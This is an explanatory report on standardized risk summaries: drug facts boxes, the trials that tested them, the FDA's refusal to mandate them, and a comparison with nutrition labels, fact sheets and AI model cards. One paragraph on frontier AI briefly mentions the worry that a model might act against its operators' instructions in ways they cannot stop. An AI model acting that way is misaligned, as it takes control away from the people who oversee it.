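# Standardized summaries of risk: drug facts boxes, nutrition labels, fact sheets and AI model cards

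## What is a standardized risk summary, and what is it meant to achieve?

A standardized risk summary briefly describes a product's dangers, and often its benefits or contents, in the same format for every producer. The most familiar example is the nutrition panel on a packet of food. Other formats cover medicines, industrial chemicals and investment products, and in recent years researchers and companies have written similar documents for artificial intelligence (AI) systems. The summaries are meant to let people who will never read the technical file learn the main facts from a page and compare them with those for a rival product.

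Lunesta, a prescription sleeping pill, has both kinds of document. Its manufacturer writes a long label for doctors, which the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews and approves. The August 2019 version, the FDA's *Highlights of Prescribing Information*, is 29 pages long, and the last four are a guide for patients. The section on clinical studies covers six trials with 2,100 participants. It describes Lunesta as "superior to placebo" (a dummy pill) at getting people to sleep and keeping them asleep, but gives no figures in minutes.

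*Key drug facts left off labels, experts say* (Associated Press, 2009) reported results from the FDA's 403-page internal review of the sleeping pill Lunesta. On average, patients who took it fell asleep 15 minutes sooner and slept 37 minutes longer than people on placebo, but they still met the criteria for insomnia. Lisa Schwartz and Steven Woloshin, two physicians at Dartmouth, put the results into a one-page table. *How Well Does A Drug Work?* (WNYC, 2014) describes the table as having one column for people who took Lunesta and another for people who took a sugar pill. It shows that the Lunesta group took 30 minutes to fall asleep, compared with 45 for the other group, and slept 37 minutes longer. Readers will differ on whether that benefit is worth taking a pill every night.

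The table is a drug facts box. According to Wiencke's 2008 magazine article *Patients deserve data about drugs*, the top of the box covers the drug's purpose, who should consider taking it and what monitoring they need. The middle gives the trial results, and the bottom gives the date of approval. The box is easy to confuse with the "Drug Facts" panel that US law requires on non-prescription medicines, but the two have little in common beyond the name. Catlin and Brass (2018) review the panel's limits in *The Effectiveness of Nonprescription Drug Labels in the United States*.

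### Standard form and comparable figures

A standardized summary fixes the items, their order, the units and the wording for all producers. An advertisement can be short without being standardized, because the advertiser still chooses what to mention. Schwartz and Woloshin (2013), in *The Drug Facts Box*, report that only 13% of the drug advertisements they analysed in popular magazines had any data on benefit. Fixed items remove that choice. They also make gaps visible, because a missing fact leaves an empty cell instead of going unnoticed, as it could in free text. Wang, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the Prescription Drug Information System*, suggest that such empty cells could strengthen readers' trust in the source, but do not present this as a finding.

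Fixed wording and units matter for a similar reason. Wang and colleagues point out that people interpret phrases such as "low probability of side effects" differently. A number leaves less room for differing interpretations.

The FDA's long drug labels already have the same 17 sections in a fixed order. The evidence of benefit is in section 14 and the safety data are in another section, so a doctor with practice can find the information. But the labels are too long to be summaries, and the Lunesta label shows that a required section may not include any numbers.

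A fixed format does not make the numbers in it comparable. Two figures are comparable if a competent person using the same method on both products would have produced them. The salt figures on two tins of soup are comparable because any good laboratory could run the same analysis on both. Side-effect rates for two drugs often are not, because one trial may last longer than the other, enrol older patients, or ask about headaches instead of waiting for patients to mention them. The Lunesta label includes a caution that rates from different drugs' trials "cannot be directly compared".

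The comparison inside a drug facts box is sound because the people on the drug and the people on placebo took part in the same trials under the same conditions. Comparing one box with another is riskier, because their trials may have differed in both respects, but patients often need that comparison. Wang and colleagues note that a new antidepressant may join more than 20 established ones, while most trials test a drug only against placebo. Statisticians can use network meta-analysis to link separate trials through the comparisons they share, but the results are large sets of numbers that are hard to summarize.

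The word "comparable" has a looser sense in writing about AI. *The CLeAR Documentation Framework for AI Transparency*, by Chmielinski, Newman and colleagues, defines documents as comparable when they follow a well-defined format "in process, content, and presentation". Two documents could largely meet that standard while containing scores from different tests. A reader choosing between products needs the figures themselves to be comparable.

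Comparability also has a drawback. Chmielinski and colleagues note that a common schema leaves less room for what is specific to each product, so some information will be lost. They contrast software that looks for cancer in medical scans with software that filters spam. For the scanner, the main figure should probably be the share of real cancers it catches, because missing a cancer is so harmful. For the spam filter, overall accuracy may be more useful, because losing a legitimate email can be as bad as letting junk through. Requiring the same headline number for both would mislead the users of at least one of them.

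### Absolute risk, relative risk and reference values

Suppose 2 in 100 people have a stroke over some period, compared with 1 in 100 among people who take a certain drug. An advertiser can truthfully claim that the drug halves the risk, but it is also true that one fewer person in every 100 has a stroke and the other 99 take the drug without that benefit.

The first claim is about relative risk, a percentage change in a number that the reader may not know. The second is about absolute risk, which is how many people out of a stated number have the outcome. If p is the risk without the drug and q the risk with it, the relative reduction is (p − q)/p and the absolute reduction is p − q. The relative reduction is 50% whether the risk falls from 40 in 100 to 20 in 100 or from 2 in 10,000 to 1 in 10,000. The absolute reduction is 20 in 100 in one case and 1 in 10,000 in the other, a two-thousandfold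 difference. In the WNYC report, Woloshin compares this to a half-price sale, which may justify a long drive for a television but not for chewing gum.

Mixing relative and absolute figures can mislead even when both are accurate. If a drug lowers the rate of stroke from 2 in 100 to 1 in 100 and raises the rate of serious bleeding from 1 in 100 to 2 in 100, the two changes are the same size. A company that advertises "half the risk of stroke" and mentions "one extra bleed per 100 patients" makes the benefit look far larger than the harm.

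Schwartz and Woloshin cite an advertisement claiming that Lipitor, a cholesterol drug, cut the risk of stroke "by nearly half". Over four years, the stroke rates were 2.8% without the drug and 1.5% with it, a difference of 13 strokes per 1,000 people. (Schwartz and Woloshin give the higher rate for Lipitor, evidently by mistake.) They also cite numerous studies in which patients and physicians who saw only the relative reduction overestimated the benefit.

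Even an absolute number can be hard to judge without a reference value, a fixed figure to compare it with. In a six-month trial described in the Lunesta label, 12.8% of patients on the drug stopped treatment because of an adverse reaction, compared with 7.2% of patients on placebo. The drug itself probably caused about 6 in 100 patients to stop, rather than one in eight.

Other fields use other reference values. Few shoppers know whether 1.2 grams of salt is a lot, but most can make some sense of "20% of a daily allowance". An AI model's score of 40% on a biology test could be weak or alarming, depending on whether trained biologists score 90% or 20%.

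Whoever picks the reference value has a good deal of influence over the reader's judgment. Wang and colleagues describe how the maker of lecanemab, a drug for Alzheimer's disease, announced that it had reduced patients' decline by 27% compared with placebo. The difference was 0.45 points on an 18-point scale, though the company's statement did not mention the scale's length. This means the placebo group worsened by about 1.7 points and the treated group by about 1.2. All of these numbers are correct, but a family deciding on a treatment that carries a 12.6% risk of brain swelling would probably react to them differently. This is a strong reason to set the reference value for every product before anyone knows which ones it will favor.

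### Four results a summary can have

A summary can have four distinct results. People may see it, understand it, or choose differently because of it, and the producer may change the product. For food, that change is usually a new recipe, called reformulation.

These results roughly build on one another, but achieving one is weak evidence that the next will follow. When researchers give volunteers a page and quiz them on it, they learn whether people can understand it, but little about whether anyone would notice it in a pharmacy. Someone may also understand a label and still buy the same biscuits, out of habit or because they are cheap. The people who read a summary may not be the people at risk. Doctors and insurers read drug information on behalf of patients, and Wang and colleagues stress that these groups have different questions. Patients want to know what a treatment will do to their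 daily lives, while insurers want to know whether it is worth more than existing treatments.

A producer's changes can also skip the earlier links. A company that must print an embarrassing figure may alter its recipe before any reader sees the label. It may equally find a way to improve the figure without making the product safer.

Woloshin hoped the drug facts box would have effects at the far end of the chain. He told WNYC's listeners that it should steer people towards drugs that work, which is a change in choice. He also said that drug companies would run better trials once they realized people were looking at the numbers. That is a change by the producer, though in the evidence rather than the drug. Each study in the following sections concerns one or more of the four links, and which links it concerns determines how much it can prove.

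### Why the formats exist

The maker of a product usually knows more about its dangers than the people exposed to them, a problem economists call information asymmetry. A patient cannot run a clinical trial, and a worker cannot test a solvent for its effect on the liver. The maker also has a reason to be selective about what it discloses. US drug companies spent more than $4 billion on advertising to consumers in 2011, according to Schwartz and Woloshin, and over $10 billion in 2024, according to Wang and colleagues.

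What regulators learn about a product does not always reach the people who use or prescribe it. The FDA approved Zometa, a drug for the excess calcium that some cancers cause, at a dose of 4 milligrams. The label included a warning that 8 milligrams could damage the kidneys. But Schwartz and Woloshin found that it left out another trial result the FDA had, a rise in deaths from 19% to 33% at the higher dose. A standardized summary is an attempt to get such facts to these people by making someone responsible for reporting the same information for every product.

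The same problem arises with AI. Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable general-purpose AI models, which can answer questions, write software and carry out long tasks on a computer. Some of the harms that worry governments and the companies themselves are severe, meaning many deaths or very large-scale damage. A model might help someone make a biological weapon or attack a power grid, or it might act against its operators' instructions in ways they cannot stop. Developers test for such abilities and publish the findings in reports that can run to hundreds of pages. Outsiders can seldom repeat the tests, and the people exposed include many who never use the product. Nobody can count catastrophes with and without a given model, as researchers count strokes with and without a drug in a clinical trial.

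### Four formats side by side

Besides the drug facts box and the nutrition label, this report covers fact sheets and model cards. In chemicals and finance, suppliers use a fact sheet to describe the hazards of a substance or the costs and risks of an investment under prescribed headings. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed the model card, a short structured document about a trained AI model. Details vary between countries, and the table gives the usual arrangement for each format.

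| Format | Who measures | Who fills it in | Who checks | Can readers compare the figures? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug facts box | Mostly the drug company, in its trials | Independent researchers, mainly from FDA reviews | FDA reviewers check the trial data; no regulator checks the box | Drug against placebo, yes; one drug against another, with caution |
| Nutrition label | The food company, by laboratory analysis or from ingredient data | The food company | Food regulators, by spot checks | Largely, since the law fixes nutrients and units |
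| Fact sheet | The supplier, often relying on other people's data | The supplier | Inspectors or financial supervisors, mostly after publication | In part: the headings match, the methods and inputs may not |
| Model card | The AI developer | The AI developer | Usually nobody outside the company | Seldom, since each developer chooses its own tests |

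## Do drug facts boxes help people judge medicines?

Since 2004, researchers have tested drug facts boxes, or tables much like them, on more than 15,000 people. Most readers can find the right number in such a table, and most can tell which of two drugs works better. None of the tests tracked which medicines people got from a pharmacy, so the evidence is much stronger on what people understand than on what they take.

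### The Lunesta box, row by row

A drug facts box begins with what the drug is for and who should consider it. For Lunesta, this information conflicts with the advertising. In VPM's *Deconstructing Lunesta* (2007), Schwartz went through a commercial aimed at Americans who had "trouble turning off their restless minds". She objected that such wording can make healthy viewers wonder whether they have a disease. A large 2003 trial of the drug used stricter criteria, enrolling people who slept less than six and a half hours a night, took more than 30 minutes to fall asleep, or both.

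The sleep rows rest on a trial in which 788 adults with insomnia took Lunesta or a sugar pill daily for six months, according to MedShadow's *Project Deceptive?*. Those who took Lunesta fell asleep 15 minutes faster and slept 37 minutes longer than those who took the sugar pill. MedShadow compares these results with a claim on the drug's website that Lunesta helped most patients "fall asleep quickly and stay asleep for up to 7 hours". The claim has no placebo figure, so a reader would probably credit the pill with the whole night's sleep. CBS News adds that patients reported no meaningful improvement in alertness the next day, which may matter more to them than falling asleep sooner or sleeping longer.

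The rows on harm also need a placebo column. Schwartz complained to Dartmouth Medicine that advertisements have "huge laundry lists of side effects" and often fail to highlight the ones that are more common than on placebo. The first page of Lunesta's FDA-approved label has a similar list, which includes unpleasant taste, headache, drowsiness and seven other reactions without individual rates. The rates are in a later table, which the online drug directory NDCList reproduces. In that trial, 34% of people on the 3-milligram dose had an unpleasant taste, compared with 3% on placebo. For headache, the figures were 17% and 13%. Lunesta probably caused the bad taste in about 31 of every 100 people and a headache in about 4, but the list doesn't show this difference.

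Readers can use the approval date at the bottom of the box to tell roughly how long doctors have had to notice rare or delayed harms. New evidence can change the advice on a drug, as it did with Lunesta. In 2014 The Medical Letter, a bulletin for prescribers, reported that the FDA had made the manufacturer lower the recommended starting dose to 1 milligram. A new study had found that 3 milligrams in the evening could impair driving, memory and coordination for more than 11 hours. Any box written for the 3-milligram dose would have needed revision.

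Schwartz and Woloshin also published a box for Abilify, an antipsychotic that doctors add when an antidepressant has not worked well enough. In two identical six-week trials, patients on Abilify improved by 3 points more than patients on placebo on a 60-point depression scale. An additional 11% of patients had a clinically important response, by the trials' definition, than on placebo, and an additional 4% gained a substantial amount of weight. Akathisia, a severe restlessness that makes it hard to keep still, developed in 25% of patients on Abilify and 4% on placebo. The journal articles on the trials nevertheless described the drug as "well tolerated", and the advertisement listed akathisia with headache and nausea.

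The choice of trials and outcomes for a drug facts box could make the same drug look better or worse. Schwartz and Woloshin wrote a handbook to make this choice repeatable. For the consumer box, they use the longest and largest late-stage trial that measured outcomes for patients, and combine trials only if the designs are identical and the results similar. They also envisage a longer version for physicians, with the scales, the cut-offs and the data from every late-stage trial the company submitted.

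### Tests of whether people can use the table

When Schwartz and Woloshin first proposed the box, the FDA doubted that consumers would understand the data. The two physicians started by testing only the benefit part on 203 people, and 97% read the percentages correctly.

In 2007 Schwartz, Woloshin and Gilbert Welch tested a full table for tamoxifen, a drug that some women take to prevent a first breast cancer. The table had nine rows and two columns, and readers got no instructions. The 274 participants answered four of five questions correctly on average. Most (89%) found the percentage of women on tamoxifen who got a blood clot in the legs or lungs. Fewer (71%) could do the subtraction needed to find the difference in breast cancer rates between the tamoxifen and placebo groups.

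The study used a convenience sample. It included 186 people who had attended a Dartmouth lecture series on medicine or came from a Dartmouth center for shared decision-making, and 88 veterans and relatives in clinic waiting rooms. People who attend medical lectures in their free time are probably better than average at reading medical tables. The study also had no control group, so it could not show whether the table was better than anything else.

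In 2009, the team published two randomized controlled trials with national samples in the *Annals of Internal Medicine*. HealthDay's *Ads Featuring 'Drug Facts Box' Help Educate Consumers* reports that the trials included 231 and 219 adults aged 35 to 70. Everyone saw advertisements for two drugs. One group also saw a drug facts box for each drug, while the control group saw the "brief summary", the dense text on risks that US law requires in print advertisements. The drug names were invented, but the data were real.

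The first trial used two heartburn medicines, one of which clearly outperformed the other. Wiencke reports in *Drug info boxes contain "just the facts, ma'am"* that 70% of the 109 people with boxes recognized that this drug was "a lot more effective", compared with 8% of the 122 controls. Asked which drug they would choose for bothersome heartburn, 68% of the box group picked the better one, compared with 31% of the controls. According to HealthDay, about 80% of the box group and 38% of the controls realized that the two drugs had similar side effects.

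The second trial concerned a statin (a cholesterol drug) and a blood thinner, which people take to prevent heart disease. When asked how much the statin reduced risk, 72% of the box group and 9% of the controls answered correctly. Wiencke says the question was about heart attacks, while HealthDay says it was about deaths, for which the reduction was less than 1 percentage point. Among the controls, 65% overestimated the benefit by a factor of ten or more. The box therefore raised people's opinions of an effective heartburn drug and lowered their opinions of a preventive drug whose benefit most had thought was far larger.

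These are very large effects for a one-page document, but the comparison favored the box. The standard advertisements had no data on benefit, so the control group could only guess. The trials are good evidence that people will use benefit data once they have them, but poor evidence that a table works better than a sentence with the same figures. The boxes also added the year of approval and alternative treatments, according to KFF Health News' *Study Researches Ways of Getting Drug Information to Consumers*.

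The heartburn choice was also easier than many real ones. One drug worked much better than the other and had similar side effects, so the researchers could count everyone who chose it as right. Whether to take Abilify has no single right answer, because a patient must weigh a modest chance of relief against a larger chance of restlessness.

### What the trials could not measure

Even a perfect table of trial results leaves out whatever the trials were too short or too small to detect. In slides titled *Communicating uncertainty about benefits and harms of pharmaceutical products*, Schwartz and Woloshin give the example of Tysabri, a multiple sclerosis drug that its manufacturer withdrew after two unexpected cases of an often fatal brain infection. The drug returned to the market once researchers had identified who was at risk, but new cases then appeared in the supposedly low-risk group.

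Benefits can be uncertain too, because many trials measure a surrogate outcome, a laboratory result or scan that doctors hope will predict how patients fare. For instance, a drug may lower cholesterol without anyone having checked whether it prevents heart attacks. Wang and colleagues note that fewer than a third of the new cancer drugs the FDA approved between 2006 and 2023 had evidence that patients lived longer.

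In a 2011 online randomized trial of 2,944 US adults, Schwartz and Woloshin tested whether a few sentences could explain this. Henry (2011) reports in *Even brief explanations help patients make better medication decisions* that 39% of participants mistakenly believed the FDA approves only "extremely effective" drugs. Each participant saw two pairs of drugs. In one pair, one drug reduced heart attacks and the other had only been shown to lower cholesterol. In the other pair, the drugs were equally effective, but one was newly approved and the other had been in use longer.

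After reading a short explanation of surrogate outcomes, 71% of people chose the drug that reduced heart attacks, compared with 59% of the control group. A similar explanation about the limited safety record of new drugs raised the share who chose the older drug from 34% to 53%. According to Global Family Doctor's *Communicating uncertainties about prescription drugs to the public*, explanations that only described the uncertainty worked as well as those that told people what to do, which matters for regulators that want their summaries to inform people without steering them.

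The gains of 12 and 19 percentage points are smaller than those of 2009, and nearly half the people who read the warning about new drugs still did not choose the older drug. The researchers also acknowledged that the participants "were making hypothetical choices between drugs" (quoted in Medical Xpress, *U.S. public may not be aware of important uncertainties about drug benefits*, 2011). Researchers are still looking for the best wording. *Alternative Presentations of Overall and Statistical Uncertainty for Adults’ Understanding* (2024), for example, describes parallel online randomized trials of how well people understand the uncertainty in a trial's results.

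### The FDA's three experiments

In 2010, the US Congress asked the FDA to determine whether standardized summaries of benefit and risk in drug advertising would improve decisions. The FDA's *Implementation of Section 3507 of the Patient Protection and Affordable Care Act* describes three experiments the agency ran before declining to require the summaries. All three used invented drugs and recruited people who had the relevant condition. The agency had no box to promote, so its results are a useful check on those from Dartmouth.

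In the first experiment, about 4,800 people with high cholesterol saw a print or television advertisement for a drug that worked either well or poorly. Some versions included figures on the drug's benefit in one of several formats, while a control version had none. Participants could not look back at the advertisement when they answered questions, so the experiment was partly a test of memory. Of those who saw a print advertisement with the benefit both as a number out of 100 and as a percentage, 42% later gave the right figure, compared with 3% of the control group.

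In the second experiment, 5,068 people with heartburn saw one of 20 versions of a print advertisement. The versions had different combinations of numbers and words in a box, and some boxes had neither. This time participants could look back at the advertisement. Depending on the question, 75% to 89% of those who saw absolute frequencies and percentages gave the right number, compared with 0% to 23% of those who saw no numbers. Adding the difference between the drug and the placebo ("18 percentage points more") or a verbal label ("more people had heartburn relief") did not help.

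In the third experiment, the FDA tested placebo rates by showing 2,000 people with chronic pain different advertisements for a fictitious drug, Gilarix. About 40% of those who saw a placebo rate could report it, compared with fewer than 2% of those who did not. People who saw a large gap between the drug and the placebo thought the drug worked better than people who saw a small gap did. In its summary, the agency also reported that perceived benefit was high among people who saw "no differences". This probably refers to advertisements without a placebo rate. If so, leaving out the rate makes a weak drug look stronger.

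The FDA also asked 596 physicians to rank versions of the Gilarix advertisement. Most preferred a version that included the placebo data and gave only the number of people who improved. Some researchers had recommended a "mixed frame", which also gives the number who did not improve. But consumers who saw the mixed frame were worse at recalling the placebo rate.

All three experiments showed that people can take in numbers. But in the cholesterol experiment, the format had no effect on people's attitude to the drug, their perception of its benefits and risks, or their intention to ask about it or take it. This does not necessarily mean that numbers inform people without influencing them.

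In the same experiment, people who saw figures for the effective drug had a more positive attitude than people who saw figures for the weak one, thought it worked better, and were more inclined to seek information about it. Readers therefore probably didn't ignore the figures. Useful figures should improve people's opinion of a strong drug and worsen their opinion of a weak one, so adding them to adverts may hardly change the average across both. A summary can work well without making people more or less favourable to medicines in general.

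People in the experiment also generally thought the effective drug was less risky than the weak one, although the two advertisements listed the same risks. A strong benefit row seems to influence how people read the harm rows below it.

Figures on harm can change opinions too. Wang and colleagues describe a study in which researchers made mock advertisements for the Alzheimer's drug lecanemab with prominent data on severe adverse effects. People who saw them thought the drug was riskier and less effective, and were less likely to say they would ask a doctor about it or consider using it. The result may differ from that of the cholesterol experiment because the numbers were more alarming, as a chance of brain swelling or bleeding is hard to overlook.

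### Is it the numbers or the box?

To separate the effect of the box from that of its contents, researchers need to give both groups the same facts in different layouts. Brick, McDowell and Freeman (2020) did this in *Risk communication in tables versus text* with "fact boxes", a later version of the format that covers treatments in general. They noted that most earlier studies had no control group that received the same content. All 11 earlier experiments they found favoured the box, and nine used convenience samples. They suspected that studies without an effect might have gone unpublished.

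Their own trial was a registered report, so the journal approved the design before they collected data. They also fixed their statistical tests in advance. They recruited 2,305 UK residents, matched to the census, through the polling company YouGov. Each participant read a summary, as a table or plain text, about either antibiotics for children's ear infections or flu vaccination for older adults. Participants then answered 12 questions with the summary still in view, such as how many children out of 100 on antibiotics had a ruptured eardrum.

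People with the table answered 79.6% of the questions correctly, and people with the text answered 69.7%. That is a little over one more correct answer per 12 questions, or 0.39 standard deviations. The difference appeared for both topics and at every level of education, and was perhaps largest among people who were worst with numbers. The table group also rated their summary slightly more engaging, at 3.70 out of 5 compared with 3.45.

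The table below compares this gain with those from earlier trials. The questions differed between trials, so the percentages are only roughly comparable.

| Trial | Source | What the comparison group saw | What the other group saw | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statin, 2009 | Wiencke | Fine print with no benefit figures | Drug facts box | 9% and 72% |
| Cholesterol drug, print advertisement | FDA | No benefit figures | A number out of 100 | 3% and 38% |
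| Cholesterol drug, print advertisement | FDA | A number out of 100 | The same number with a table | 38% and 52% |
| Ear infections and flu | Brick and colleagues | Text | The same facts in a table | 70% and 80% |

In the FDA's print experiment, giving people the figure improved results by about 35 percentage points, and putting it in a table added another 14. Brick and colleagues found that the table alone added 10 points. Most of the gain in the 2009 trials therefore probably came from giving people benefit data, and a smaller part from the layout. The FDA's heartburn experiment supports this, since people who saw advertisements without numbers did badly even when the advertisements included a box.

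The box still matters, because a gain of 10 points is large for a change that costs almost nothing. The fixed format is also meant to stop advertisers from leaving out a drug's benefit, but these experiments did not test that use.

The layout did not affect what people decided. When Brick and colleagues asked participants whether they would recommend the treatment to a relative, 63.4% of the table group and 61.3% of the text group said yes. Trust in the information was also almost identical. A neutral format should ideally produce similar results, since both groups had the same facts and neither treatment was clearly right or wrong.

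The researchers invited everyone back after five weeks, and 1,666 people (72%) returned. Answering from memory, the table group got 29.8% of the questions right and the text group 27.7%. On the four questions that asked for an exact number, participants averaged about 0.1 correct answers. When participants saw their summaries again, the table group's score rose back to 77.5% and the text group's to 65.4%.

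To help with a decision, a drug facts box therefore has to be available when people decide, for instance in the doctor's office. Someone who reads one in a magazine will have forgotten nearly all the figures by the time they see a doctor two months later.

### Percentages, frequencies and charts

Specialists have long disagreed about whether to write "5%" or "5 out of 100", which is known as a natural frequency. Many guides recommend natural frequencies, but the trials of drug tables give little reason to prefer either form. In the other half of their 2011 research, which also had 2,944 participants, Schwartz and Woloshin found that percentages alone worked as well as percentages with frequencies, and sometimes better. They now use percentages alone.

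The FDA's cholesterol experiment is mild evidence for the opposite, since people who saw two formats together were the most likely to report the drug's effect correctly. The difference may be due to the task, because repetition probably helps people who have to remember a number but only adds clutter for people who can look at the table. The FDA also found that people who saw an absolute frequency could convert it to a percentage but not to a relative figure such as "33 times better".

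*Efficacy of Three Numerical Presentation Formats on Lay People's Comprehension* (Aubertin, Frese and colleagues, 2023) compared natural frequencies, percentages and bar charts in a fact box about antibiotics for acute bronchitis. The 227 participants were new members of a research panel in Berlin. Most of them answered correctly, and the three groups had nearly identical scores on exact figures and on the general meaning. Among people who saw percentages, those with less education did worse on exact figures than those with more, but there was no such gap among people who saw natural frequencies.

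This was a pilot study, and its evidence on education is weak. Each group had only 8 to 16 people with no more than a secondary school certificate, and many answers were missing. Only 2.7% of the people the panel invited signed up. Aubertin and colleagues point out that the evidence for natural frequencies comes mainly from a different task, in which people work out how likely they are to be ill after a positive test.

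Readers can mistake natural frequencies for sample sizes. In the trial by Brick and colleagues, 1,519 people left comments, and about 8% of them wrote about the sample size. Many complained that 100 or 1,000 people were too few for a reliable study, because they took "out of 100" to be the number of patients in the trial rather than a way of expressing a rate. A fact box writer could avoid this by stating the real number of participants. About 3% of commenters noticed that the summary had no sources, which YouGov had left out by accident, and some of them said they could not judge whether to trust the information.

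Charts helped most on television. In the FDA's cholesterol experiment, 28% of viewers recalled the benefit correctly without a visual aid, compared with 48% with a pictograph (rows of small symbols), 52% with a table, 56% with a pie chart and 69% with a bar chart. In print, bar charts and tables were about equal, at 53% and 52%. Readers can go back to a table, but television viewers have only a few seconds, and a bar chart is easier to take in quickly. For a printed summary, including the absolute numbers seems to matter much more than the choice of format.

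### From the questionnaire to the prescription

Researchers asked the participants in all these trials to read the summary, so the trials left almost untested whether people would see it otherwise. Being seen is the first of the four results a summary can have.

Patients also cannot buy prescription drugs without a doctor, but Woloshin told HealthDay that doctors often prescribe the drug a patient asks for, so better-informed requests should lead to better prescriptions. That is plausible, but none of these trials observed a consultation. The only physicians in them were the 596 whom the FDA asked to rank advertisements, and their rankings may have little to do with what they prescribe. A literature review for the FDA found that quantitative information improves understanding but that relatively few studies had looked at behaviour.

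It is also unclear whether a box would increase or reduce the use of medicines. David Katz, a physician at Yale, told HealthDay that his patients often refuse a drug after hearing its long list of side effects. A box with a benefit column might persuade some of them to take it. The 2009 control group's tenfold overestimates of benefit suggest that other people would lose interest in preventive drugs. Whether either change would improve health depends on the drug, and researchers could find out only by following patients for months or years.

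The evidence on comparing drugs is also incomplete. In the heartburn trial, participants could compare two boxes because the difference between the drugs was large. The trials did not test whether readers would notice when two boxes are based on studies of different kinds of patients.

Some of the researchers who tested drug facts boxes have had ties to organizations that produce them. Schwartz and Woloshin later co-founded Informulary, a company that produces the boxes, and owned shares in it when they reviewed the evidence in 2013. McDowell worked at the Harding Center for Risk Literacy in Germany, which publishes fact boxes. These ties are a minor worry for the findings on comprehension, because the FDA reached the same result with larger samples.

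If a country put drug facts boxes on its medicines, researchers could answer many of these questions by comparing prescriptions before and after. Wang and colleagues report that the guides US patients receive at the pharmacy still focus on harms and often omit benefits, and that European package leaflets also lack information on benefits. As a result, researchers have had little opportunity to study how patients use such information outside an experiment.

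## Why did the US regulator decline to require drug facts boxes?

The FDA has twice declined to require drug facts boxes, first in 2008 and again after Congress asked about them in 2010. In 2008 its managers thought they knew too little about whether a box would help anyone. By the second refusal, the agency's own experiments had shown that readers can use figures on benefit and harm, but it argued that no single format could work for every drug.

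### From a pilot project to an act of Congress

Between 2007 and 2008, eight medical officers from the FDA's Office of New Drugs volunteered to draft boxes for drugs the agency had already approved. They worked with Schwartz and Woloshin, who wanted to test their handbook and hoped that FDA reviewers would eventually write a box for every new drug. According to the FDA's final report to Congress, the officers liked the idea but found it hard to write a useful and accurate box for some drugs, such as those with several approved uses, many important trials, a long list of warnings or complicated dosing instructions.

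The officers may also have had difficulty because they drafted the boxes from approved labels. Schwartz and Woloshin take their data mainly from the FDA's reviews of each application, which always include the results of the late-stage trials. Labels often omit these results. The Abilify label, for example, gives no figures on how well the drug works against depression, and an officer working only from such a label would have had nothing to put in the benefit rows. FDA guidance recommends "less detail" in labels when a drug's effects are typical of its class or a trial's results are hard to translate into practice.

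FDA managers heard about the officers' concerns in August 2008. They could have required companies to submit a box with each application, recommended boxes without requiring them, or had the agency's own officers write them. They decided not to require the boxes.

The next year, the FDA's Risk Communication Advisory Committee, a panel of outside experts, took a more favourable view. It recommended that the FDA adopt a standard format for the leaflets that patients receive at the pharmacy, with the drug facts box as the model. The committee called the box a "conceptual standard" and wanted it rigorously evaluated before anyone adopted it.

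Congress took up the idea in March 2010, in section 3507 of the Affordable Care Act, President Obama's health reform. The section gave the FDA one year to report on whether standardized summaries would improve decisions. If the FDA concluded that they would, it had to propose regulations within three years of the report. However, the section covered print advertisements and other promotional material, whereas the committee had recommended the box for pharmacy leaflets.

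When the year was up, the FDA sent Congress a plan for three more years of research instead of an answer. Schwartz and Woloshin protested that doctors and the public should not have to wait that long. The final report was more than two years late. Its title page has no date, but it mentions a progress report from June 2013.

### What goes in, and when a sentence is better

While the research was under way, the FDA brought the advisory committee back in 2011 to discuss advertisements. Dr. Col, one of its members, asked how anyone would decide "what gets in the box". A writer could choose harms by their severity, by how much more common they are on the drug than on placebo, by the strength of the evidence, or by whether they are permanent. These criteria can favor different harms, such as a passing headache that affects one patient in six or a fatal infection that may affect one in a thousand.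 The handbook by Schwartz and Woloshin can make such choices more consistent, but someone still has to decide which harms matter most.

Dr. Brewer was more concerned about conflicting evidence. If a drug had one observational study and one small randomized trial in which the dosing had gone wrong, he thought a sentence or two about each would help more than a row of numbers without context. He preferred a number when the evidence was solid, but he did not know where to draw the line.

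His suggestion is sensible, but it relies on the writer, usually the drug company, to be frank. Wang and colleagues cite an analysis of new cancer drugs in which the labels reported fewer than half of the uncertainties that FDA reviewers had considered important to the approval. If a box allows sentences in place of numbers, companies with disappointing numbers will have a reason to prefer sentences. Someone other than the company would need to decide when the evidence is too uncertain to give a number.

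Other members worried about patients who differ from those in the trials. Dr. Huntley-Fenner pointed out that a table would not prompt people with other health problems to ask the questions they should. Dr. Andrews considered adding bold notes or line graphs about different populations and durations, but said that a printed advertisement had limited space, a television commercial had even less, and every option had drawbacks. *"Drug Facts" Box Not Ready For Prime Time, FDA Advisory Cmte. Says* reported that the committee liked a standardized format but feared that differences in risk between populations could make it useless.

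### The FDA's reasons

In its final report, the FDA set three conditions for any standardized format. It had to be consistent and broadly applicable across all promotional labeling and advertising, be usable by clinicians, patients and consumers, and improve health care decisions. The agency accepted that numbers can help people understand a drug, and thought a box might meet all three conditions for a drug with a single use or straightforward trial data.

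The FDA objected that many drugs have several uses, and that even a single use may have several trials that disagree. A small box has no space to explain such evidence, and a writer who picks the largest or most recent trial may misrepresent the drug. The agency concluded that a box would not "broadly improve" decisions, and that it could not issue regulations that did not apply to all products. Its literature review had also found no format clearly better than the others, which weakened the case for requiring one by law.

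The medical officers had raised most of these difficulties in 2008, along with more technical ones. One was the composite endpoint, a result that counts any of several events, such as death, heart attack or admission to hospital. If a drug improves the total mainly by preventing hospital admissions, readers may still think it prevents deaths. Most of the problems have a possible fix, but nearly every fix makes the page longer.

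| Difficulty | How a single box could mislead | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Several approved uses | Readers may apply a benefit in one illness to another | A separate box for each use |
| Composite endpoint | Readers may credit the drug with preventing the worst event | A row for each event, if the trial had enough of them |
| Several doses | Figures for one dose may not hold for another | A column for each dose |
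| Different kinds of patients | An average hides people at higher risk | Separate rates, if the trials reported them |
| Conflicting trials | One trial can make the drug look better or worse than all the evidence does | A combined result, a column for each trial, or a sentence |

### Should difficult drugs prevent boxes for simple ones?

The weakest step in the FDA's argument is its conclusion that, because boxes might work for only some drugs, it should require them for none. Congress had asked whether standardized summaries would improve decisions. The FDA added the condition that one format must suit all promotional material, and its argument depended mainly on that condition. Without it, the agency could have required boxes for drugs with one use and clear trial results, the group for which it thought they might succeed.

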